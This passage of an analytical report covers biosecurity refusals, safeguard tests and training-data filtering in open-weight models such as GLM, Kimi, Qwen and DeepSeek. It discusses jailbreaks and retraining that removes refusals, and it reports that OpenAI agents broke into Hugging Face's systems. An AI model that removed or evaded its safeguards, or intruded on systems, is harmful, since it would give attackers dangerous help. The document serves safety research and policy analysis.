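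BioTIER has tested only direct requests so far. SecureBio plans to add jailbreaks, prompts in languages other than English, and ratings of how useful the answers are. Testing in other languages could matter for models from China, because a model whose developer wrote most of its refusal examples in Chinese might refuse more often in Chinese than in English. A user who wanted dangerous help, however, could choose whichever language worked.

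Scores for hosted models can also change without announcement. In the three months while SecureBio was completing its work, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts, after Google added refusals at the API level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused less than before, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A downloaded model stays the same unless its owner modifies the file, so a test result from July will still apply years later.

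SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability, and argues that closed models' safeguards therefore offer little practical security if people can freely download capable, permissive alternatives. This is true for someone who can run or rent an open model and gets comparable help from it. But the safeguards still keep the best systems out of that person's reach, and four months can give defenders time to prepare. UK AISI similarly argues that in hacking, defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

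### What the comparisons hold equal

CAISI tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions. For the safeguard tests in its GLM-5.2 report, it used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as the public gets them, with the companies' own filters on, including any classifiers for biology or hacking. It downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding filters. It did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, and it warns that tests of those services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

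This is a sensible way to find out what a determined member of the public can get, since they can run GLM-5.2 without a classifier but can't switch off Anthropic's. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's published science and mathematics scores, so a faulty installation is unlikely to have distorted the results.

But the comparison doesn't show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably. When an American model declines a biology question, the refusal may come from the weights or from a separate classifier that blocked the exchange. Such filters can make a large difference, as Google's change to Gemini shows. Without them, an American model might comply more often than CAISI's figures suggest, and the gap with GLM-5.2 might shrink. The gap might also remain large, since American companies put considerable effort into refusal training too.

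Different questions call for different pairings:

| Chinese model | American model | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, no filters | Public service, filters on | What a member of the public can get from each |
| Downloaded weights, no filters | The same service with filters off | How well each developer trained its model to refuse |
| The developer's own hosted service | Public service, filters on | How well each company protects its service |
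| Downloaded weights, no filters | Downloaded weights of an American open model | How the two countries' open models compare |

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 used the pairing in the first row. CAISI could probably have used the pairing in the second row too, because it ran its capability tests on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards disabled. Publishing refusal rates for both those versions and the public ones would show how much of the American models' advantage comes from the safeguards.

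A comparison with an American open model may be the most useful one for the open-weight debate. In 2025, one of the four American models CAISI tested was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. But NIST's announcement gives a single figure of 8% for the American reference models, so readers of the announcement can't tell how gpt-oss compared with R1-0528. If gpt-oss resisted the jailbreak about as well as the closed models, DeepSeek could not blame its poor result on publishing weights.

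Other studies have the same problem. Fasano and colleagues also compared a downloadable model, GLM-5.3, with protected products, the "safeguarded" Claude models. BioTIER tests whatever a model's user would encounter, and SecureBio lists measuring model-level refusals separately as one of its future improvements.

Filters added outside a model can protect ordinary users, but they don't stop the few who want a weapon, because those users can run the model without them. Chinese developers can fairly point out that most people use their models through an app or another company's service, where filters may apply. The *Nature* paper on R1 reports better safety with DeepSeek's risk control system than without it. Developers can also tell businesses to add a moderation model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, before offering a downloaded model to the public.

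American services are also vulnerable to jailbreaks. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that rarely complies with a set of public jailbreaks may therefore still comply with new ones.

### When users change the weights

All of these results describe models as released, with refusals that users can remove. CAISI calls its own results "a lower bound" because it tested only how easily people could misuse a model through prompts. Someone prepared to alter GLM-5.2 can get it to answer at least as large a share of dangerous requests as it did in CAISI's tests, and probably nearly all of them.

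The tests that DeepSeek's new policy requires before it releases weights have the same limit. They leave out the service-level safeguards, but the model still has its trained refusals. To learn what an altered copy could do, the company would need to test one.

Removing refusals costs very little compared with training a model, because the person doing it starts with everything the developer has already paid for. Adding refusals is also cheap, which gives some idea of the scale. Zhao and colleagues used about 200 million tokens of extra training to make small Qwen3 models much safer. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or 180,000 times as many:

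(3.6 × 10^13) / (2 × 10^8) = 180,000.

Training on a few hundred million tokens can change how a model responds to dangerous questions without removing most of its scientific knowledge. Further training can reverse that change, as it can other learned behaviors.

Removing refusals from the largest models takes more hardware, but one skilled person can rent it, make the change once and publish the altered copy. Anyone who downloads that copy gets a model that no longer refuses, without needing the skill or money to change it.

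Differences in refusal rates between open models therefore matter less than they appear to. GLM-5.2 complied with fewer sensitive biology requests than the other Chinese models in CAISI's test, which is an advantage as long as people use the released version. Once someone has removed the refusals from two models, the one with more biological knowledge is more dangerous, regardless of which originally refused more. Removing refusals doesn't give a model biological knowledge it lacks, which is the main reason to consider filtering its training data.

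Refusals in open models are still useful. Most people never alter a model, and some who ask a dangerous question on impulse will give up when it refuses. Honest businesses also benefit from a model that behaves well by default, and they can add their own protection. The Next Web describes one new tool, Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against plain-language rules. A business can run it alongside a Chinese model to block requests the model would have answered.

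## What silence and test results can show about filtering

A common argument holds that the leading Chinese developers leave dangerous material in their training data. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. The developer reports no hazardous-knowledge filter.
2. A developer that had such a filter would say so.
3. The model answers dangerous questions in detail.
4. So the developer did not filter its data.

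This combines two arguments, one from silence about filtering and one from the model's answers, and each has to be sound without the other. The second also relies on the unstated assumption that a model trained on filtered data couldn't answer in detail.

The developers generally report no biology filter. But DeepSeek and Moonshot describe part of their data processing only in reports on older models, and Alibaba's Qwen team mentions "safety" labels without defining them. A reader who finds no biology filter in one model's report has checked only some of the places where the developer might describe one.

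### Why a developer might filter and keep quiet

AI companies compete on their training data, and Chinese developers seldom disclose even how much text their quality filters remove. A list of removed topics could also help someone with bad intentions by showing which subjects experts consider most dangerous and which papers to use for retraining. The Chinese and European rules on training data don't clearly require anyone to tell the public about a weapons filter. A company might also worry that drug researchers would avoid a model with gaps in its knowledge of biology.

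These are good reasons to withhold details, but weaker reasons to hide that a filter exists. OpenAI disclosed the biosecurity filter for its gpt-oss models in one sentence that revealed almost nothing sensitive. DeepSeek had reason to publish a similar sentence after Anthropic's chief executive criticised its model over bioweapons in February 2025, but its later reports on V4 and V4.1-Flash describe no biology filter.

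Some developers of specialised biology models have disclosed their filtering, and Maiwald and colleagues give two examples. The training data for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. These examples are biased because a developer that filtered in secret could not appear among them.

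The weight of silence depends on *q*, the chance that a developer with a filter would keep quiet about it. Suppose that developers without a filter never mention one, and that a reader first puts the chance of a filter at *p*. After finding no mention, the reader should lower it to

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

Starting from even odds, the chance that a silent developer filtered its data drops to 9% if one filtering developer in ten keeps quiet, to 33% if half do, and to 47% if nine in ten do. Nobody knows this share, *q*, but it has probably fallen. Few people expected a Chinese technical report to discuss weapons data in 2024 or 2025, so silence in the reports on Qwen2 and Kimi K2 is only weak evidence that their developers didn't filter. By autumn 2026, Moonshot was willing to announce that it had cut hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it had cut biology material too,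 it would have had little reason not to say so.

### Why a detailed answer proves little

A model can write fluently about a pathogen and get nearly everything wrong. O'Brien and colleagues wanted false biology papers for one of their experiments, so they gave a language model a sample of the style. The sample describes the anthrax bacterium in the confident tone of a textbook, but claims that it is cone-shaped and grows in small, orange, square colonies. A reader with no microbiology might not notice the errors, and a keyword count like CAISI's wouldn't detect them.

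Multiple-choice tests do check whether answers are correct, but a model can get answers right without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the test of knowledge close to weapons work, compared with 25% for random guessing. Many of the questions are also harmless. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models against harmful retraining, cites one about the advantages of a particular method for screening DNA orders, which defenders need to know.

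Shortcuts can't explain the best Chinese scores, however. DeepSeek-R1 got 86% on WMDP-Bio. Suppose it chose the longest option whenever it didn't know the answer, and that this worked 46% of the time. It would still have had to know about three-quarters of the answers:

(0.86 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.74.

That is evidence against a broad and effective filter on the subjects WMDP covers, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It is only very weak evidence against a narrow filter that removed detailed protocols for making a pathogen more dangerous but kept the virology textbooks, because the public WMDP questions barely cover the material such a filter would target.

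OpenAI's gpt-oss is a counterexample to the idea that a knowledgeable model must have had unfiltered data. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares it with Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight Alibaba model for programming. Meta ran the tests to decide whether to release a coding model of its own. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
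|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 83.2 | 86.3 | Not given |
| WMDP-Chem | 65.9 | 73.3 | Not given |
| BioLP-Bench (finding mistakes in procedures) | 12.5 | 25.0 | Not given |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.0 |
| Meta's test of protocols for stand-in organisms | 51.0 | 50.3 | Not given |

The model with a declared biosecurity filter, gpt-oss, did better on five of the six tests and about equally well on the other, so anyone who inferred filtering from these scores would have picked the wrong model. The comparison shows that differences in general ability can easily hide a filter's effect, since gpt-oss worked through each problem at its highest reasoning setting and Qwen3-Coder is a programming model that answers without extended reasoning. It doesn't show that filtering is useless. The table also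 includes one of the few published scores for a Chinese model on the Virology Capabilities Test. That score is slightly above the expert baseline, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

OpenAI researchers looked for an effect of the company's data cuts and didn't find one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. But this comparison mainly tests the halving. OpenAI also ran an older CBRN filter over the gpt-oss data, and the researchers don't say whether o4-mini's data went through the same filter. If it did, the comparison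 can't show whether that filter worked.

### What a filter would leave behind

An effective filter should lower a model's scores on hazardous subjects relative to its general scores. A tester could measure this effect by plotting hazardous-subject scores against general scores for many models, drawing the trend line, and checking how far below it a given model falls. The models used for the trend line must have been trained on unfiltered data. R1's near-tie with American models on WMDP-Bio would be less informative if those models' developers had filtered their training data, as some American companies say they do.

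A gap between a model's biology and chemistry scores can also wrongly suggest filtering. Qwen3-Coder scored 17 points lower on WMDP-Chem than on WMDP-Bio, while gpt-oss scored only 13 points lower. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised another Qwen3 model's chemistry score by about 7 points but its biology score by only half a point. Qwen3-Coder's weaker chemistry score therefore probably reflects how it answers, and a filter isn't needed to explain it.

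The next place to look is the base model, which has not yet learned to refuse. If the gap comes from pretraining data, the base model should have it too. Base models are poor at following instructions, but O'Brien and colleagues used a method that doesn't need any. The tester gives the model a question, adds one possible answer, and calculates the average penalty per token,

−(1/*L*) Σ ln *P*(token | question and earlier tokens),

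where *L* is the number of tokens in the answer. The tester repeats this for each option and counts the one with the lowest average as the model's choice. The model never sees the options side by side, so it can't compare their lengths, and it never gets a chance to decline. Anyone with the weights can do this. The method is much harder than the usual format: in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on the full multiple-choice test and 46% this way.

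The last sign of filtering is slow relearning. A tester trains the model on the missing subject and measures how much text it needs to match an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred training steps or fewer restored abilities that developers had tried to suppress after pretraining. Their own filtered models withstood far more steps. Training on harmless text is a useful first check because it needs no sensitive data. If a model's virology score jumps after training on some encyclopedia articles, the model already had the virology knowledge.

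| Cause of a low score on a hazardous subject | Gap in the base model? | Recovery with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No | Fast |
| Suppression of knowledge after pretraining | No | Fast |
| Hazardous-knowledge filter | Yes | Slow |
| Pretraining data that happened to lack the subject | Yes | Slow |
| Post-training that skipped the subject | Probably not | Depends on the skill |

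A model might show all three signs even if its developer never filtered out hazardous knowledge. The developer might not have obtained the papers because they were behind a paywall, or a quality filter might have removed badly scanned copies. Tests can establish that the knowledge is missing, but only the developer can say whether it removed that knowledge on purpose.

### Who has looked for these signs

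No one appears to have published a search for all three signs in a DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM model. Shanghai AI Laboratory's scores for DeepSeek and Qwen models from 2025 allow a rough comparison of general and hazard-specific knowledge, and they show no large gap in biology. O'Brien and colleagues compared their small models with OLMo, Llama, Tulu and Gemma models, none of which is Chinese.

Wallace and colleagues tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 reasoning model on biology, and found that on most tests at least one open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. But they retrained only gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that their results therefore understate the other models' worst-case capabilities. Meta did no retraining in its study and names it as future work.

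The missing experiment would not take much computing power. O'Brien and colleagues retrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model in about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 15 times as many parameters for each token, so the same amount of text would take roughly 500 chip-hours at the same efficiency. The real figure would be higher, because the whole model has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs many chips just to hold it in memory, but the job would still be modest for a government institute. Finding a comparable model trained on unfiltered data would be harder, since nobody outside Moonshot can train a second Kimi.

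### When a refusing model knows the answer

The Qwen team used base models to write unsafe examples for Qwen3Guard, which illustrates the difference between refusing to produce unsafe text and being unable to. A chat model has the same pretraining as the base model it is built on. An outsider who saw only the chat model's refusals might have concluded that Alibaba had filtered unsafe material out of the pretraining data, even though the base model could still produce unsafe text.

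However, the examples are weak evidence of expertise. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that other Qwen models labelled most of them by majority vote. The labels recorded whether an answer was unsafe, what kind of harm it involved and whether it was a refusal, but not whether a recipe would work.

OpenAI's tests measured the same difference. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues retrained it, it scored above human experts. Some of that gain came from further training in biology and web browsing, but they attribute part of it to the end of the refusals. They also trained a version only to stop refusing. That version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general science scores.

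### Kimi K3's missing exploits

Kimi K3 is a capable model, but it never managed the most serious kind of attack in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. A reader might infer that Moonshot had filtered hacking material out of K3's training data.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another explanation. Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude models about general knowledge, programming and tool use. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced cyberattack requests, so those answers would contain little on the subject. K3 could then match American models on ordinary tests without learning their attack skills. If so, Anthropic's safeguards affected K3 much as a data filter would, without Moonshot having built one.

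The distillation explanation is plausible but unproven. The two institutes call their results preliminary and don't mention distillation as a cause. The Decoder sees support in the fact that the institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards, which revealed skills that the public versions mostly withhold. That fits the explanation, but it shows only what Anthropic's customers couldn't get, not what Moonshot used. K3 may instead have had too little training in building attacks. GLM-5.2 never reached the top level either, and any weaker model would fall furthest behind on the hardest tasks.

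Without the hacking cuts, Moonshot's next release, K3.1 Pro, solved almost three times as many of the company's in-house attack tasks as K3, and the gain came entirely from post-training. This makes it unlikely that a pretraining filter had left K3 without the necessary background, though Moonshot could have restored what a filter had removed. The gain doesn't show whether K3's post-training lacked attack skills because of Claude's refusals or because Moonshot had worked on other things.

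### The distillation allegations of 2026

The theory about K3 depends on a wider dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published those records, and it competes with the companies it accused.

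The US government took up the charge in April, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. In July, he alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies, including all four developers discussed here. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said that Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They considered the Chinese government "likely" to have been aware of the campaigns,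 a weaker charge than having directed them.

On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations baseless and a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them, and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. An embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development. According to a Fudan University analysis, the allegations are preparation for export controls and sanctions aimed at models and algorithms.

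Independent observers disagree about both the facts and the terminology. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of public evidence and to K3's own technical advances. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* accepts that Chinese labs have worked around the limits of American services, but argues that this should be called jailbreaking or abuse because distillation is standard industry practice. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a November Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. The review makes a blanket denial hard to believe, but it covers Chinese organisations in general and doesn't establish what K3 was trained on.

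### What a distilled model inherits

American officials and companies often warn that distillation strips out safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says distillation may let malicious actors copy a model's core abilities without its safety measures, and Anthropic mentions bioweapons as one of the dangers. Kratsios's April warning, however, was about guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports.

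Anthropic's warning is compatible with The Decoder's theory that safeguards on the American model leave the copy less dangerous. A developer can collect millions of the American model's useful answers and discard every refusal. The new model then doesn't learn to refuse, but it also isn't trained on the answers that the American model withheld. If the developer keeps the refusals, the new model may learn to decline questions that its own pretraining equipped it to answer, and a tester could mistake these refusals for missing knowledge.

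Distillation can also carry hazardous knowledge past a developer's own filter, because many questions about sensitive virology look like ordinary research and the stronger model would answer them. Distilling on carefully filtered data may instead keep unwanted abilities out of the new model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a small experiment in which other researchers tried this with models of at most 500 million parameters.

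The known allegations give little reason to think that the Chinese models got their biology this way. Anthropic says the three companies sought capabilities in reasoning, programming and tool use, and mentions no biology campaign. The amounts of text also look small next to pretraining. If each of Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion, or about 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Kimi K2. Even with exchanges ten times as long, the share would be under 0.5%. That much text can teach a model to work through problems, which might make it better at using virology it has already learned, but most of its scientific facts must come from elsewhere.

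American companies may soon make the evidence even harder to interpret. In September, the three agencies suggested that the companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling the distillers. A Chinese model trained on altered answers could do badly on some subjects because it had learned errors, and its developer might not know why. The records that China's GB/T 45652 standard calls for could help the developer find the cause. Outside testers, who can't see those records, might mistake the weakness for a result of filtering.

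## Whether filtering by these developers would reduce risk

Filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data for the next DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM model would probably make that model less useful to someone planning an attack. It is less certain that filtering would reduce the overall risk, because the same person might use another model, restore the missing knowledge, or rely on skills the model learned after pretraining. Filtering could also hinder vaccine researchers and others working on defence.

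### The case for filtering

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the file. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people in policy, describes refusal training as "behavioral, not epistemic", meaning that it changes a model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge. If filtering kept the model from learning hazardous material, removing its refusals reveals much less. Experiments on small models support this, and filtering has held up longer against attempts to undo it than the post-training methods that researchers compared it with.

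Filtering training data can reduce risk only by as much as the unfiltered model would have increased it, so it prevents little harm if that model would have given an attacker little information beyond what is in a library. The argument for filtering therefore gets stronger as models improve, but a developer has to decide whether to filter before pretraining, when it can only guess how capable the model will be.

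### Other models are already public

Critics can reply that one company's filter achieves little while people can still download unfiltered models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports a similar argument from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that restricting American developers of powerful AI is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

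The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. OpenAI relied partly on this idea when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could, assuming an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They then compared the result with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

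| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (short answers) | 54% | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished procedures) | 12 specialists with PhDs | Clearly better than all three |

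In outside tests by SecureBio, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best open and closed models on the tacit-knowledge test scored within five points of the expert baseline.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" over existing open models. Because they retrained only their own model, the comparison, if anything, overstated gpt-oss's marginal risk. OpenAI also reports that its safety advisers found that the retrained model fell short of "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. METR (2025) externally reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

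The comparison also shows how one company's choices affect another's. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had reported no biology filter for the models that OpenAI used as its baseline. If those models had been less capable in biology, gpt-oss would have added more risk by this measure, and OpenAI would have had a weaker case for releasing it. A Chinese developer can now use gpt-oss as a baseline to justify releasing its own model.

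Each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the best public model scores 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and that ten more models come out, each scoring 2 points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal increase of 2 points, but the best public score has risen to 70. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The baseline has moved since August 2025. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found in 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking.

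A single company's filter helps most when its model would otherwise be the best one available to the public. Suppose the best public model scores 50, and a new one would score 60 without a filter and 45 with it. The filter keeps the best public score at 50 instead of 60. If a rival then releases an unfiltered model that scores 58, the benefit shrinks from 10 points to 2. The filter therefore delays the rise in the best public score, perhaps by only a few months. Filtering a model that trails its rivals does almost nothing by this measure. Small models are a partial exception, because someone with one gaming computer can't easily switch to a model that needs racks of chips.

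Filtering would reduce risk far more if all the leading developers did it, since the least careful one largely determines what the public can get. Özcan and colleagues point out that, because the industry has no common standard, one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. But fairly few companies would have to agree. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

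Even a complete agreement to filter would leave older, unfiltered models in circulation. These should become poorer substitutes as newer models reason better, but an attacker could ask an old model for facts and paste its answers into a new, filtered one.

### Restoring what the filter removed

This trick could work because filtered models can use information in a prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from doing this by adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering questions about sensitive biology even when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. But every defence the researchers tested failed when they also trained the models on sensitive papers, and someone with a downloaded model can combine the two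 methods in the same way.

Search tools also reduce the value of a filter, because a model can use them to look up information that was removed from its training data. A person could use the same search engine without the model, though. A search may leave a record with the search engine or a publisher, while a model that recalls a fact from its weights leaves no trace outside the user's computer. An attacker can avoid leaving a search record by downloading a large archive of papers in advance, though that takes some planning.

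Further training restores knowledge more permanently, and it may be especially effective on models of genetic or protein sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to recover abilities that developers had tried to filter out of such models, either by training the models on the missing data or by probing, in which a small program learns to read useful information from a model's internal activity. A model may therefore have learned something relevant to the excluded viruses from the remaining data.

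These results make controlling access to the data more important. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes the biosecurity researcher Jaspreet Pannu, who thinks that legitimate researchers should have access to hazardous biological data but that nobody should post it for anonymous download. A skilled attacker needs little more than some computing time to get around a filter if the missing data is on a public website, but may never get the data if it is behind an identity check.

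The objection that filtered knowledge can be restored is therefore strong against claims that filtering makes a model safe. It is weaker against the claim that filtering reduces risk, because the trained virologists who could most easily restore that knowledge probably need the model least.

### Skills that come from post-training

A pretraining filter can't remove a skill that the developer adds later. Z.ai states in its model card for GLM-5.3 that "every gain comes from post-training", which includes the model's large gains in hacking. A filter on the base model's training text might have slowed this progress, but Z.ai would still have rewarded the model for finding security flaws.

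A model's ability in biology probably depends more on pretraining than its ability in cyberattacks does, because developers can't check biology answers as quickly and cheaply as they can test a cyberattack by running it. Biology also relies heavily on facts about particular organisms, most of which a model can't work out by trial and error on a computer.

GLM-5.3's other scores fit this explanation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 91.72% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. CAISI had measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, so months of post-training that more than doubled one hacking score hardly changed this one. The comparison is rough because different testers ran the two models and the scores are close to the maximum. Z.ai reports that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, rose from 54.7% to 62.5% between the two models when both could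 use tools. Post-training can evidently improve how a model finds and applies scientific information, even if it adds few facts to the weights.

OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss is more direct evidence. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the model's performance in biology, training it on several existing question sets and a new set of laboratory procedures with mistakes inserted by another model. They created the new set because gpt-oss trailed experts most at finding such mistakes. The retrained model still didn't reach the expert baseline. The researchers suggest that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning, and that further pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have raised the scores more.

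The contrast with hacking isn't perfect, though. The same researchers also trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, and its scores on harder ones barely improved. Z.ai's success a year later probably depended heavily on the number and variety of its simulated workspaces, so a developer with a similarly large collection of biology exercises might make more progress than OpenAI did. Better reasoning can also raise a model's score on laboratory troubleshooting without adding any knowledge, as it did for a Qwen3 model in Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests.

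Developers should therefore also filter post-training data, as Moonshot did for hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. They would need to check answers distilled from other models, scientific question sets and reinforcement learning tasks. Filtering pretraining data would still reduce biological risk more than hacking risk, because even a model that reasons better needs some knowledge of biology to reason about.

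### The cost to science and defence

People who worry that safety measures hurt defenders often cite Hugging Face's experience in July 2026. AI agents from OpenAI had broken into its systems, and its staff wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

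Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems during the analysis. Using AI, it reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The company advises others to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that didn't work.

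This is good evidence that defenders benefit from capable open-weight models, but weaker evidence about filtering. Hugging Face's first attempts failed because safeguards blocked the requests, and nothing suggests that the commercial models lacked the knowledge to read the log. The company writes that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Filtering hacking material out of GLM-5.2's training data might have made it worse at investigating the attack, since a model has to recognise an attack to explain it. Filtering out biology material would have made little difference.

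A comparable case in biology might involve a hospital laboratory that suspects a deliberate outbreak and wants help interpreting an unusual sample. An overcautious hosted model could refuse, and a filtered open model might not know enough. Asking the developer to relax a safeguard wouldn't give the filtered model the missing knowledge. The laboratory could give it the relevant papers, but an attacker could get around the filtering in the same way.

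O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted service could use that weakness by filtering the model and keeping sensitive documents in a separate database that only trusted users can search. An open-weight developer could publish a filtered model and offer verified researchers either this service or an unfiltered model. How well this works depends on who gets access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who work on defensive security, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Chinese developers might also struggle to vet foreign biologists, or might decide not to admit them.

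Poorly chosen filters would remove more useful knowledge from a model. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which biological data is truly risky, so some guess and leave out all viral data. That would remove much of what a vaccine researcher needs. In controlled experiments, narrower filters caused little or no measurable loss in general science, but broad exams may not detect the loss of a specialist subject. Before publishing a filtered model, a developer could ask virologists and public health laboratories to try it on their ordinary work.

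### Chinese AI or open weights in general

Some American analysts see Chinese AI itself as the main danger. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of China's advanced AI, calls these systems "a serious and growing threat" to the United States and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries most that an authoritarian government, of which China's is the most capable, will build stronger AI than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he says this danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights.

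Filtering public models wouldn't address that concern, because a government could have its own model trained on the data the companies removed, and a developer can keep an unfiltered version for itself.

Amodei also opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells closed models, was the most prominent company not to sign a July letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed it after Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models with the open-source software that now runs much of the internet.

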